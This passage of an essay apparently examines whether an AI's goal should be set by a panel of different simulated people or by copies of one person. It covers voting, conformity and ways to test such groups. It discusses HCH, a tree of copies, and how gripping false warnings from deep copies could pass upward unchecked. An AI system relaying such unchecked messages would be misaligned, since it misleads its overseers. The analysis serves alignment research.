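Each new member of a panel has to be modelled separately, whereas copies of one person need no further modelling after the first. If developing a method of modelling people takes an amount of work F and applying it to one person takes c, a panel of n people takes F + nc. The extra members would add little work if nearly all the difficulty lay in developing the method, but much more if each person needed years of recordings and separate checks.

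Each extra member also adds a chance of error. If each model independently has a 5% chance of misrepresenting its subject in some important way, there is a 37% chance that at least one of nine models does. As with defects of character, a panel is worse than copies of one person if a single bad model can do harm, and better if it takes a majority. A panel would give no protection against an error in the method itself, which would affect every model.

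Some modelling choices have no neutral option. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives an example in which the writer thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch. A faithful model of the writer might need legs, a couch and somewhere to walk. A designer using one template can fit the simulation to that person's habits, but a designer using a panel of nine must either do this for each member or provide one standard environment, which will suit some members better than others and may give the better-suited members more influence.

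If specifying each person takes a lot of work, a small panel gives most of the protection against a defective majority. With a 10% chance of a defect in each candidate, the chance that most members are defective is 10% for one person, 2.8% for a panel of three, 0.9% for five and 0.09% for nine. But the chance of at least one defective member rises from 10% to 27%, 41% and 61% as the panel grows, so each added person makes the panel more dangerous until the designer has a way to stop one member from doing harm alone.

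## Conflicts of interest and coordination

Even decent panel members who want different outcomes have reasons to distort what they tell each other. When they do, the group decides on worse evidence than its members have. Copies of one person start with the same aims, so they have fewer reasons to distort what they say, but conflicting aims are only one cause of bad group decisions.

### Why members exaggerate

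Suppose the panel asks two members to each score the dam's risk from 0 to 10, using separate evidence. One lives in the valley and the other plans the city's power supply. The panel will cancel the dam if the scores add up to 10 or more. Both members care about safety, but the resident would cancel at a total of 6 or more, and the planner only at 14 or more.

If the planner reports honestly, the resident gets the decision she wants by adding 4 to her score. If the resident reports honestly, the planner gets the decision he wants by subtracting 4 from his. But if he expects her to add 4, he must subtract 8, and if she expects him to subtract 8, she must add 12. The adjustments soon exceed the range of the scale, and the scores then contain very little information about the dam.

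In *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, Li, Rosen and Suen (2001) analysed committees whose members have independent information but conflicting preferences. Pooling the information improves decisions, but the conflict leads members to manipulate, obscure and exaggerate what they know. Voting limits this by reducing finely graded evidence to a few ranked categories. For example, a member who can only vote "build" or "cancel" cannot claim that her evidence is five times as strong as it is.

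When a panel votes, a member with overwhelming evidence has no more influence than one with a hunch. If members' errors are independent and normally distributed, and the decision is close, a large group that votes is only about as accurate as a group 64% of its size that averages honest scores. Two copies of the engineer would want to cancel the dam at the same total score, so neither would gain by misreporting. They could therefore share their full scores, which a panel with conflicting aims can't safely do.

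### Why people who agree might vote against their own evidence

Li and Suen (2013) explain in a review of research on committees that voting only on one's own evidence can be irrational even when all the members have identical preferences. A vote matters only when it changes the outcome, so a member should consider what evidence the others must have seen for her vote to be decisive.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that this reasoning can defeat the purpose of a unanimity rule. Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each of three jurors has a private clue that is right 80% of the time. Each juror wants to convict if guilt is more likely than innocence, and conviction requires all three votes.

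Suppose one juror's clue points to innocence and the other two jurors vote as their clues suggest. Her vote matters only if both others vote to convict, which means that both their clues point to guilt. Each clue multiplies or divides the odds of guilt by 4, so two clues for guilt and one against make the odds 4 to 1. She should therefore vote to convict, despite her own clue.

If every juror always did this, the votes would carry no information. The jurors have no reason to change their behaviour when those with a clue of innocence vote to convict two-sevenths of the time. The chance that any one juror votes to convict is then:

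- 0.8 + 0.2 × 2/7 = 6/7 if the defendant is guilty
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 2/7 = 3/7 if the defendant is innocent

A vote to convict now doubles the odds of guilt, so two votes multiply them by 4. This exactly offsets the third juror's clue of innocence and leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting. The jury convicts an innocent defendant with probability (3/7)³, or 7.9%, compared with 0.8% if all the jurors had voted on their own clues.

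| Jury and rule | Convicts an innocent defendant | Acquits a guilty defendant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors, unanimity, votes follow clues | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| 3 jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| 3 jurors, majority | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 11 jurors, unanimity, votes follow clues | Almost 0% | 91.4% |
| 11 jurors, unanimity, strategic votes | 13.7% | 37.2% |
| 11 jurors, majority | 1.2% | 1.2% |

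When jurors vote strategically under a unanimity rule, the larger jury convicts more innocent people than the smaller one. Majority rule is far better on both counts with 11 jurors. Even the strategic jury of three is wrong about 22% of the time overall, compared with 20% for one juror alone.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the theory on groups of three and six people. Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The theory predicted the groups' decisions less accurately.

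Copies could fall into this trap as easily as jurors, but they can easily avoid it by showing each other their clues before they vote. Since they all want the same decision given the same evidence, none of them has a reason to lie. Three jurors who pooled their clues would all vote with the majority of the clues and be wrong 10.4% of the time under either rule.

Discussion is less reliable when panel members disagree about how much evidence is enough. A juror who would convict only if 99% sure might keep quiet about a clue of guilt. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. This is a drawback of the high voting thresholds that protect a panel from defective members. A member who doubts a plan may approve it anyway, because her vote will matter only if nearly everyone else has found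 the plan sound.

### When voting has no winner

Even when its members vote honestly and have full information, a panel may have no option that a majority prefers to every other. Suppose the panel can choose a full dam, a smaller dam upstream that spares the village, or no dam. A treasurer joins the planner and the resident, and thinks the small dam would cost nearly as much as the full one but produce far less power.

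| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Full dam | Small dam | No dam |
| Resident | Small dam | No dam | Full dam |
| Treasurer | No dam | Full dam | Small dam |

The planner and the treasurer prefer the full dam to the small one. The planner and the resident prefer the small dam to none, and the resident and the treasurer prefer no dam to the full one. Whichever option the panel picks, two of its three members would prefer another.

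Whoever sets the order of votes can then choose the result. If the panel first votes between the two dams, the full dam wins but then loses to no dam. If it first votes between the small dam and no dam, it ends up with the full dam. If it first votes between the full dam and no dam, it ends up with the small dam.

If each member is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, three members produce a cycle like this in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Cycles are unavoidable when members are dividing a fixed amount and each wants as much as possible. If two members split €100 million equally and leave out the third, the third can offer one of them €60 million and keep €40 million. The member who is now left out can make a similar offer, and so on, because any two members can take the third's share.

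Bargaining can help because it lets members change the options and show how much they care. The planner might offer to move the whole village together, with its graveyard, and pay for the move out of the city's electricity revenue. The resident might then accept the full dam, and all three might prefer this package to another round of votes. But bargainers need to know what happens if talks fail, and a bad fallback invites extortion. They also need some assurance that a promise made in year 10 of a deliberation will still hold in year 200.

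### Would copies work together better than people?

Copies who rank the options identically cannot produce a voting cycle and have nothing to bargain over. Some people therefore expect HCH, Christiano's tree of copies consulting copies, to avoid the infighting of ordinary organisations. Its members share all their unselfish values, so they could adopt whatever structure worked best without anyone defending a department or a career.

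The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth expects HCH to fail much as real bureaucracies do. In an online exchange, the computer engineer Wei Dai replied that Wentworth was relying on intuitions about human institutions, which differ from HCH in two ways. Real people have different interests even when they are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so an organisation can't simply add more coordinators.

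Wei Dai supported the first point with economics. A monopolist, for example, may charge so much that some customers go without a product they would gladly have bought at cost. It would have no reason to do this if it cared about those customers as much as about itself. According to Wei Dai, standard theories of why large firms exist and why markets fail all rely on such differences in interests, and most of the inefficiencies they describe would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing.

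Wentworth thinks the main obstacle is that people find it hard to divide a new problem into parts that others can solve separately. Suppose one copy of the engineer designs the spillway and another the foundations. This works if everything that each needs to know about the other's part fits on a page. But if an unusual layer of rock means that the spillway should have a different shape, the copy who knows about the rock may not realise that it matters, and so may not tell the copy who would, even though both want the project to succeed.

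As evidence, Wentworth described working at startups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal and hardly tried to claim undue credit, but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant in the exchange described a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic, where residents spent hours each week negotiating which risks to allow. They then agreed that anyone could take any risk but had to pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Everyone trusted the others to report honestly, but the price still saved a lot of negotiation because nobody had to understand the details of anyone else's life.

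In a 2018 experiment, programmers worked in relay, each spending ten minutes on a problem before passing the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The relays solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, thought inefficiency might not matter much when labour is practically free. When another commenter made a similar argument, Wentworth replied that some work can't be delegated at any price. If the person at the top can't tell a real expert from a convincing fake, she probably can't tell who is qualified to judge experts either. If she words her question badly, all the copies below her may answer the wrong question.

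Small misunderstandings also accumulate. Suppose each copy sends five questions to the level below, there are four levels below the top, and each question has a 98% chance of reaching the next copy with its meaning intact. About 8% of the 625 copies at the bottom (49 of them) will be working on something nobody meant to ask. Copies of one person may misunderstand each other less often than strangers would, because they use words in the same way. But they will also fill a gap in the instructions with the same wrong assumption, so asking several of them may not reveal the mistake.

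Wentworth describes another failure that can happen without bad motives. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is gripping enough, the copies above will pass it on whether or not it is true. Suppose a sound warning has a 50% chance of getting past each level and a gripping false one has a 90% chance. After six levels, 1.6% of the sound warnings and 53% of the false ones get through. Even if the copies sent ten sound warnings for every false one, more than three false warnings would reach the top for every sound one.

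Wentworth seems right that shared aims are not enough, since the language models that failed to pool their facts had no rival interests. But the objection is much stronger against a tree of copies who each think for an hour than against a parliament in which each copy can spend years on the whole question, because only the tree has to divide up all the work. Wentworth makes a similar exception for a simulation of people's own long reflection, which should do as well as those people would have done anyway.

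### What copies could still fight over

Some shared values also put copies in conflict. If the engineer wants the valley's residents to get a fair deal, all her copies want the same outcome. But if she wants to live for a long time, or to be the person who solved the problem, each copy wants this for herself and the others are rivals.

Nobody has copied a person, so predictions about how copies would treat each other are speculation. The most detailed ones concern emulations, simulated human brains that could do paid work. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Copies made from the same saved state would start with the same loyalties. To stop experience from changing these loyalties, each copy could agree to be deleted after a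 short time and replaced by a fresh copy from that state.

Copies would not necessarily agree to this. Shulman points out that someone may care about her own future selves, including any copies made from her, without caring about other copies of the same original. If A makes two copies, B and C, she may care equally about both while B cares only about herself. A would then have a reason to encourage B and C to care about each other. Shulman also cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer towards the view that she dies. The question didn't cover two copies who exist side by side.

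The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced by Shulman's argument. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that people whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly, and that values may be hard to keep fixed while the rest of a mind adapts to its work. He adds that constantly replacing copies would slow innovation, because there may be no easy way to merge what different copies have learned into one mind. Hanson thinks contracts could provide most of the benefits, since copies could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist.

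Replacing copies would be especially harmful in a long deliberation. A copy who starts afresh every week can read her predecessors' notes, but she can't become someone who has thought about a question for a century. A designer who wants the copies to learn much therefore has to accept some drift in their loyalties.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes societies in which all the copies of one person form a clan. In a passage that Econlib quotes, it predicts that copies who made a plan together before splitting up to carry it out will probably feel like the same person, while copies who openly disagree will see each other as different people. Clans may therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasise their members' shared early memories over their recent opinions. This would reduce conflict but also suppress the disagreement that makes a deliberation useful. The economist Bryan Caplan,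 who quotes the passage to criticise it, expects emulations to be more like obedient robots and doubts that they would form clans.

Loyalty among copies can also be a problem for everyone else. *Cooperate or Specialize*, another piece on the economics of emulations, argues that copies would have even stronger reasons to help each other than relatives do. Firms and cities would therefore watch for nepotism and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

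Copies in a parliament could form factions as they take on different roles and lead separate lives. A copy who has spent a year defending the residents may have friends among the other defenders and want to win. The designer would make this much worse by keeping the copies whose proposals succeed and ending the rest, because each copy would have a reason to hide the flaws in her own proposal. The designer could instead decide in advance how long every copy will run, and circulate arguments without their authors' names.

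Copies may also end up with different unselfish values, because the engineer cares about cheap power, people's homes and public money, and each copy may resolve the conflicts among these differently. If different reading leads a third of her copies to each ranking in the table, the parliament will have the same majority cycle as the panel. The copies would at least understand each other's reasons, and would probably be less willing than the panel's members to make threats.

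### Agreeing too soon

A group can also suffer from too little conflict, because people tend to go along with those around them even when they can see that the others are wrong. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone almost never made a mistake. When everyone else was an accomplice who gave the same wrong answer, participants repeated it about 37% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did. If one accomplice gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often.

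Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 with 210 people, who gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 25%. Conformity was at least as common for political opinions, at 38%, so there is no reason to expect people to resist it on questions of value.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a quarter of people would hold out against any majority, and that this trait is stable. A panel of nine people picked at random would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.75^9) of including at least one such person. If the designer copied one random person instead, there would be a 25% chance that every copy held out and a 75% chance that none did. The designer could test candidates for this trait before copying one, but a person who never gives way also has drawbacks in a deliberation.

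Some people in conformity experiments go along with the majority because they want the group's approval, and others because they take the majority's answer as evidence. Copies should give that evidence less weight, since they know they tend to make the same mistakes. But the desire for approval could be stronger than usual if a copy feels that disagreeing makes her less of a member of the group.

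The rules of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, required acquittal in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* defends the logic of this rule for groups that somebody may have captured, for instance by bribing or intimidating the members. A captured group is hardest to tell apart from an honest one when everyone agrees.

Suppose each of nine independent members has an 80% chance of judging a plan correctly, and half of all plans are good. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that a single persuasive argument has won over the whole group, in which case everyone will approve the plan whatever its merits. The chance of a unanimous vote in favour is then:

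- 0.95 × 0.8^9 + 0.05 = 17.8% if the plan is good
- 0.95 × 0.2^9 + 0.05 = 5.0% if the plan is bad

A unanimous vote therefore makes it 78% likely that the plan is good. A vote of eight to one makes it more than 99.9% likely, because the dissent shows that the argument didn't persuade everyone. Even a vote of five to four, at 80%, is slightly better evidence than unanimity. A designer can't apply the Sanhedrin's rule to copies, since they will often agree simply because they are alike. But their agreement doesn't assure her that nothing has captured them.

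### Scrutiny from people with other aims

Conflicts of interest make a panel slow and partly dishonest, but they also give its members a motive to look for mistakes. The engineer's copies may accept a rainfall record that supports the dam they have spent years designing, but a resident who could lose her home has a strong reason to check the record line by line.

She also has a reason to raise objections that she knows are weak. When the others can check an objection, this mostly wastes time. If each check takes a day and one objection in twenty is sound, the panel spends twenty days on each mistake it finds, which is a short time in a deliberation that lasts for centuries. When nobody can check a claim, such as how badly she would suffer if she had to move, she can exaggerate. Opposed aims are therefore most useful to a designer when members can test each other's claims, and shared aims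 are most useful when members have to take each other's word.

People with opposed aims can also provide unusually strong evidence by agreeing. Suppose the resident always reports a danger when she finds one, and claims to have found one 70% of the time when she hasn't. Her warning multiplies the odds that she has found a danger by only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. But if she concedes that she has found none, the others can believe her, because she would have reported any danger she found. The engineer's copies can't give each other this assurance unless their roles or separate lives have given some of them a reason to want the dam to fail.

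## Mixing people and copies, and testing the group

A designer can also combine the two designs by choosing several different people and seating several copies of each. Whether this makes the group more accurate on factual questions depends on where the members' errors come from, which she can learn only by testing the members.

### Twelve seats

Suppose a group has P people with K copies of each, and averages all their answers to a factual question. Each copy's error has the three parts that van Dolder and van den Assem distinguished in the casino guesses: one common to everyone, one peculiar to the person and one peculiar to the occasion. If the parts are independent and have variances *c*, *a* and *b*, then:

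variance of the group's answer = c + a/P + b/(PK)

Extra people reduce both the personal and the occasional part, but extra copies of the same people reduce only the occasional part.

Let *c* be 0.3, *a* 0.5 and *b* 0.2, so that a single judge has an error variance of 1. The errors of two copies of one person then correlate at 0.8 and those of two different people at 0.3. The ratio of *a* to *b* is 2.5, not far from the ratio of about 2 in the casino contests. With twelve seats, the designer has these options:

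| People | Copies of each | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.36 |

Three people bring almost three-quarters of the improvement that twelve would.

The figure of 0.82 is an average over all the people the designer might have copied. Once she has chosen the engineer, the personal part of the error on a given question is a fixed bias, u, and the expected squared error is c + u² + b/K. If biases follow a bell curve with a variance of 0.5, about 23% of possible templates have a smaller bias than the typical bias of a twelve-person panel, which is 0.2. But about 5% have a bias of more than 1.4, which adds about 2 or more to the squared error. The designer can't tell from the copies' agreement whether the engineer's bias is small or large. She also sets the AI's goal only once, so she can't offset an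 unlucky choice with a lucky one later.

The value of *a* is easy to underestimate. *Precision in the Face of Noise* applies terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues to doctors who outline tumours for radiation treatment. One doctor may draw larger outlines than others on every scan (level noise) or respond unusually to one kind of tumour (pattern noise). Copies of a doctor would probably share both habits, so *a* should include both kinds of noise.

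Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers' stable tendencies accounted for 3.1% of the variation in how much they disagreed, differences between applications accounted for 24.1%, and 55.2% remained unexplained. The unexplained part may include a reviewer's lasting reaction to a particular application as well as her mood that day, so these figures don't show that *a* is small. To separate the two, researchers would need the same reviewer to score the same application twice without remembering the first score. A designer with copies could ask several of them the same question.

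On some questions, *a* may be close to zero. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment in which the psychologist J. R. Stroop had people rank weights that looked identical, so they couldn't remember their earlier rankings. Averaging one person's repeated rankings helped as much as averaging different people's. For judgments like these, copies would do as well as a panel.

### When another person costs more than another copy

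Suppose that adding a person costs F, mostly for modelling and checking that person, and that running each copy costs s. The whole group then costs P(F + Ks). For a fixed budget, the best number of copies of each person is:

K = √((F/s) × (b/a))

*Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* (Candel and van Breukelen, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for medical trials, in which researchers can pay for more therapy groups or for more patients in each group. The designer should make more copies of each person when people are expensive or when most errors are occasional. But the number of copies grows only with the square root of the cost ratio. With the variances above, she should make two copies of each person if a person costs 10 times as much as a copy, and only 20 if a person costs 1,000 times as much.

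The next table compares ways to spend a budget of 180 when a person costs 10 and a copy costs 1. In the last column, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.6, so most errors are occasional.

| People | Copies of each | Variance, mostly personal errors | Variance, mostly occasional errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.801 | 0.404 |
| 5 | 26 | 0.402 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.353 | 0.318 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.340 | 0.327 |
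| 16 | 1 | 0.344 | 0.344 |

When most errors are occasional, ten people with eight copies each do better than sixteen people with one copy each. Copying one person 170 times is the worst choice in both columns.

Copying one person can still be the best choice if each extra person adds enough expense and risk. Suppose copies cost so little that the designer can run enough of them to remove the occasional errors. Adding one more person to a group of P then reduces the variance by a/(P(P + 1)). With *a* at 0.5, the second person reduces it by 0.25, the third by 0.083 and the fourth by 0.042. If the designer thinks the expense and the risk of a hidden defect from each extra person are together as bad as 0.05 of added variance, she should stop at three people. If she thinks they are as bad as 0.3, she should copy one person.

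This calculation doesn't apply to value questions, since a resident's attachment to her home isn't an error for the other members to average away.

### Who deliberates with whom

In a mixed group, each person's copies could first deliberate among themselves and then send the rest of the group one report. This preserves each person's way of seeing the problem, because the copies can develop it before anyone else talks them out of it. It also gives each person equal weight, however many copies she has.

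However, a report that contains only a verdict can hide a split. Suppose there are three teams, each made up of five copies of one person. Two teams favour the dam by three to two, and the third opposes it by five to zero. The dam wins by two reports to one, although nine of the fifteen copies oppose it. If each team instead divides its vote in proportion to its copies' views, the dam gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2 votes out of three and loses. The reports should also include objections that only one copy raised, or the other teams may never learn of a discovery like that of the misread heading.

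Copies of one person can also do the work while different people review it. The copies' shared aims make it easier for them to produce a coherent plan, and the reviewers bring different knowledge and, in the resident's case, a strong motive to find mistakes. The template person's values still shape the plan, because the reviewers only see what the copies write. If the copies never considered a smaller dam, reviewers who can only approve or reject the large one can't choose the smaller one, so reviewers need the power to send the plan back with an alternative.

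Reviewers also can't read everything. If a thousand copies work for a century, three reviewers who read for just as long will have only 0.3% as much time in total. A random sample of 100 calculations has an 87% chance of including at least one mistake if 2% of the calculations are wrong, but only a 1% chance of including a single fatal mistake among 10,000. The reviewers should therefore pick some of the calculations themselves, starting with those the group's conclusions depend on most.

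The template person could instead choose outside advisers and make the decision herself, much as Carlsmith's ghost does. This best preserves her authority on value questions, since the advisers add knowledge but don't vote. However, the residents have no more say than before. Like a designer who hand-picks a panel, she may also leave out the people she most needs to hear. To reduce that risk, she could draw some advisers by lot and ask each adviser to name a competent person who disagrees with him.

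### Measuring shared errors

A designer who wants to know whether the members' errors differ can ask them all the same questions, whose answers she knows and they don't. She then calculates the correlation between each pair's errors and averages these separately for copies of the same person and for different people. If every member has an error variance of 1, *c* is the average correlation between different people, *a* is the gap between the two averages, and *b* is the rest of the variance. Correlations of 0.8 for copies and 0.3 for different people give the values used for the twelve seats.

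In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 language-model judges checked labels for online shopping. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. This implies that about 0.34 of the variance was common to all the judges, 0.19 (0.53 minus 0.34) was shared only within a family, and 0.47 was specific to the individual judge. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

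People may share fewer errors than language models do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so the *c* of 0.3 in the worked example is at the top of that range. The models' correlation hardly changed when the researchers removed questions whose answers might have been in the training data. A designer should likewise leave out questions that the template person may have read about.

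Errors can also correlate because some questions are hard for everybody. To check for this, Kohli sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about them, and repeatedly shuffled each model's errors within each level. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.391 for the real ones, so difficulty measured this way explained little of the correlation.

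The test needs many questions. If the true correlation is 0.3, an estimate from 100 questions can easily be off by 0.18, and one from 1,000 questions by about 0.06. Extra copies don't make up for too few questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating ten judges' votes on 100 questions as 1,000 separate observations makes the results look far more certain than they are.

The designer can use the measurements to improve the group. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members with less accurate models that made different mistakes. The panels' errors became 25 to 56% more varied by the paper's measure, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. A designer should check any swap on new questions, since some will look good by luck.

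### Where errors coincide

An average correlation doesn't show which mistakes the members share. Software engineers have studied shared mistakes because some safety systems run several separately written programs and take a majority vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and found that the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. At least two of their 48 programs failed on 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

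Most of the faulty programs went wrong in the same two places. The instructions asked whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Using a different agent or programming language didn't prevent this. Majority votes among three programs still removed the unusual mistakes, though not the most common one, and reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 and the worst case from 10,469 to 419.

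Some of the other failures came from ambiguous instructions. If the designer's question about the dam is ambiguous, a panel may misread it just as the engineer's copies would. The designer could ask several people to each write the question in their own words and see whether the answer depends on the wording.

Members may also give different answers because some know more. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, illustrate this with forecasters who estimate the chance that two coin tosses will both come up heads. A forecaster who sees the first toss will say either 0% or 50%, and so will one who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first. Their answers vary equally, but only the first forecaster's answers are related to the outcome.

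The model by Satopää and colleagues uses this relationship to separate information from noise. It compares two groups at a time, so a designer could use it to compare a parliament of copies with a panel. In simulations, the estimates became fairly precise with 100 to 200 questions. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament sponsored by US intelligence agencies and found that training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all helped mainly by reducing noise. Noise in the model includes personal and occasional errors, so the result doesn't show whether copies would have helped as much as different people.

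How the group combines its answers also matters. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise, while methods such as prediction markets also reduce bias and make better use of information. The designer should therefore test the whole procedure as well as the group's members.

### Planted errors, outsiders and roles

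A more direct test is to plant errors in the group's files and see who catches them. Suppose the designer plants twenty, such as a table with the wrong units or an argument with a false premise, and each of the engineer's copies finds twelve. If each copy finds a random twelve, two copies will together find about seventeen, but if they all find the same twelve, even a hundred copies will find no more. The designer can use the errors that every copy misses to decide what kind of outsider to look for. She should include some files without planted errors, to identify members who catch every error only because they object to everything. She should also ask several people to plant the errors, because she won't think of ones she would miss herself.

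Without planted errors, the overlap between copies can be badly misleading. If two independent checkers find 20 flaws each and 10 are the same, each has found half of the flaws the other found, which suggests a total of 20 × 20/10 = 40. If two copies find 20 each and 18 are the same, the same calculation gives a total of about 22. They have found 22 different flaws between them, so they seem to have found everything. But there could still be 40 flaws if the engineer is unable to see the other 18.

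Outsiders who take no part in the deliberation can provide another check, as long as they answer before they hear the group's conclusion. With the variances from the twelve seats, the answer from a large number of the engineer's copies would typically differ from that of twelve outsiders by:

√(0.5 + 0.5/12 + 0.2/12) = 0.75

A gap of 2 would therefore suggest that the engineer has an unusually large bias on this question, although the outsiders could be wrong instead. The common error, *c*, doesn't appear in the calculation because it moves both answers by the same amount, so agreement with outsiders can't rule out a mistake that everybody makes.

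If the copies have had roles, the designer should check how much of their disagreement remains after the roles end. Suppose 20% of the copies oppose the dam before she assigns roles, and 50% argue against it during the debate. She then ends the roles and asks each copy for its view in private. If 21% now oppose the dam, nearly all the extra disagreement was role-play. If 35% do, either the debate produced good arguments or some copies persuaded themselves by arguing their assigned side. To find out which, she can give the written arguments from both sides to new copies who never had a role. If their opposition also rises to about 35%, the arguments probably caused the change.

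Disagreement among people without assigned roles can survive discussion. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* describes a noise audit, in which researchers measure how much experts' answers differ when they judge the same cases. Seven experts estimated twenty quantities related to the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam, before and after discussing them. Their differences grew for nine quantities, shrank for seven and stayed the same for four. This suggests that misunderstanding doesn't fully explain their disagreement, but it doesn't show who was right.

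### When there is no answer key

Most of these tests compare the members' answers with known correct answers, which the designer doesn't have for a value question. She can still test the factual claims behind a moral argument, plant false premises in it, and check whether members judge the same case differently when the wording changes. But a group could pass all these tests and still care about the wrong things.

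Forecasting researchers have developed ways to score people without knowing the answers. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) used other participants' forecasts as an imperfect substitute for the outcome. For more than 1,000 people who predicted over 100 political events, these scores were close to the scores based on actual outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews reciprocal scoring, which rewards a group for matching another group's answer. In one experiment, forecasts made under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as forecasts from people scored on the actual outcome.

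These methods worked because the forecasters' answers were related to an outcome researchers could check later. On a value question, the same methods would reward members for predicting what others think. They would be especially misleading with copies, because copies could score well by sharing a prejudice.

The designer could also compare the group's answers with the range of answers that people give. If 10% of people choose an option that the panel never chooses, the panel has left out their view. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* made this comparison for questions about language. The variety of the models' errors matched that of 4.2 to 6.5 randomly chosen people, but the models reproduced the range of human answers only as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people would. A group can therefore disagree a lot and still represent people poorly. On a value question, though, a close match would show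 only that the group resembles people today, who may be wrong.

The last test is to start several groups separately and see whether they converge. Suppose the designer runs copies of the engineer and copies of a nurse, each with two different libraries, and asks how much weight, from 0 to 1, the residents' attachment to their homes should get. If both people's copies arrive at 0.7 with the first library and 0.4 with the second, the answer depends on the library, and choosing a different template won't change that. If the engineer's copies arrive at 0.7 with both libraries and the nurse's at 0.4, the answer depends on who was copied.

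If all four groups reach 0.6, the designer has less reason to worry about either choice on this question. The result would be stronger if the groups came from many moral traditions and didn't communicate. Agreement among copies of the engineer alone would show only that her values are stable.

However, convergence wouldn't show that 0.6 is correct. The groups may share a bias that nearly all people have, or the simulation may have changed them all in the same way. People who have spent centuries without ageing, raising children or needing shelter might all come to care less about homes. Varying the conditions of the simulation would help detect such changes, but every group would still consist of simulated people who had thought for much longer than anyone has lived.

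If the groups don't converge, they may have reasoned well from different values. In that case, the designer can't use better testing to decide which group to follow.
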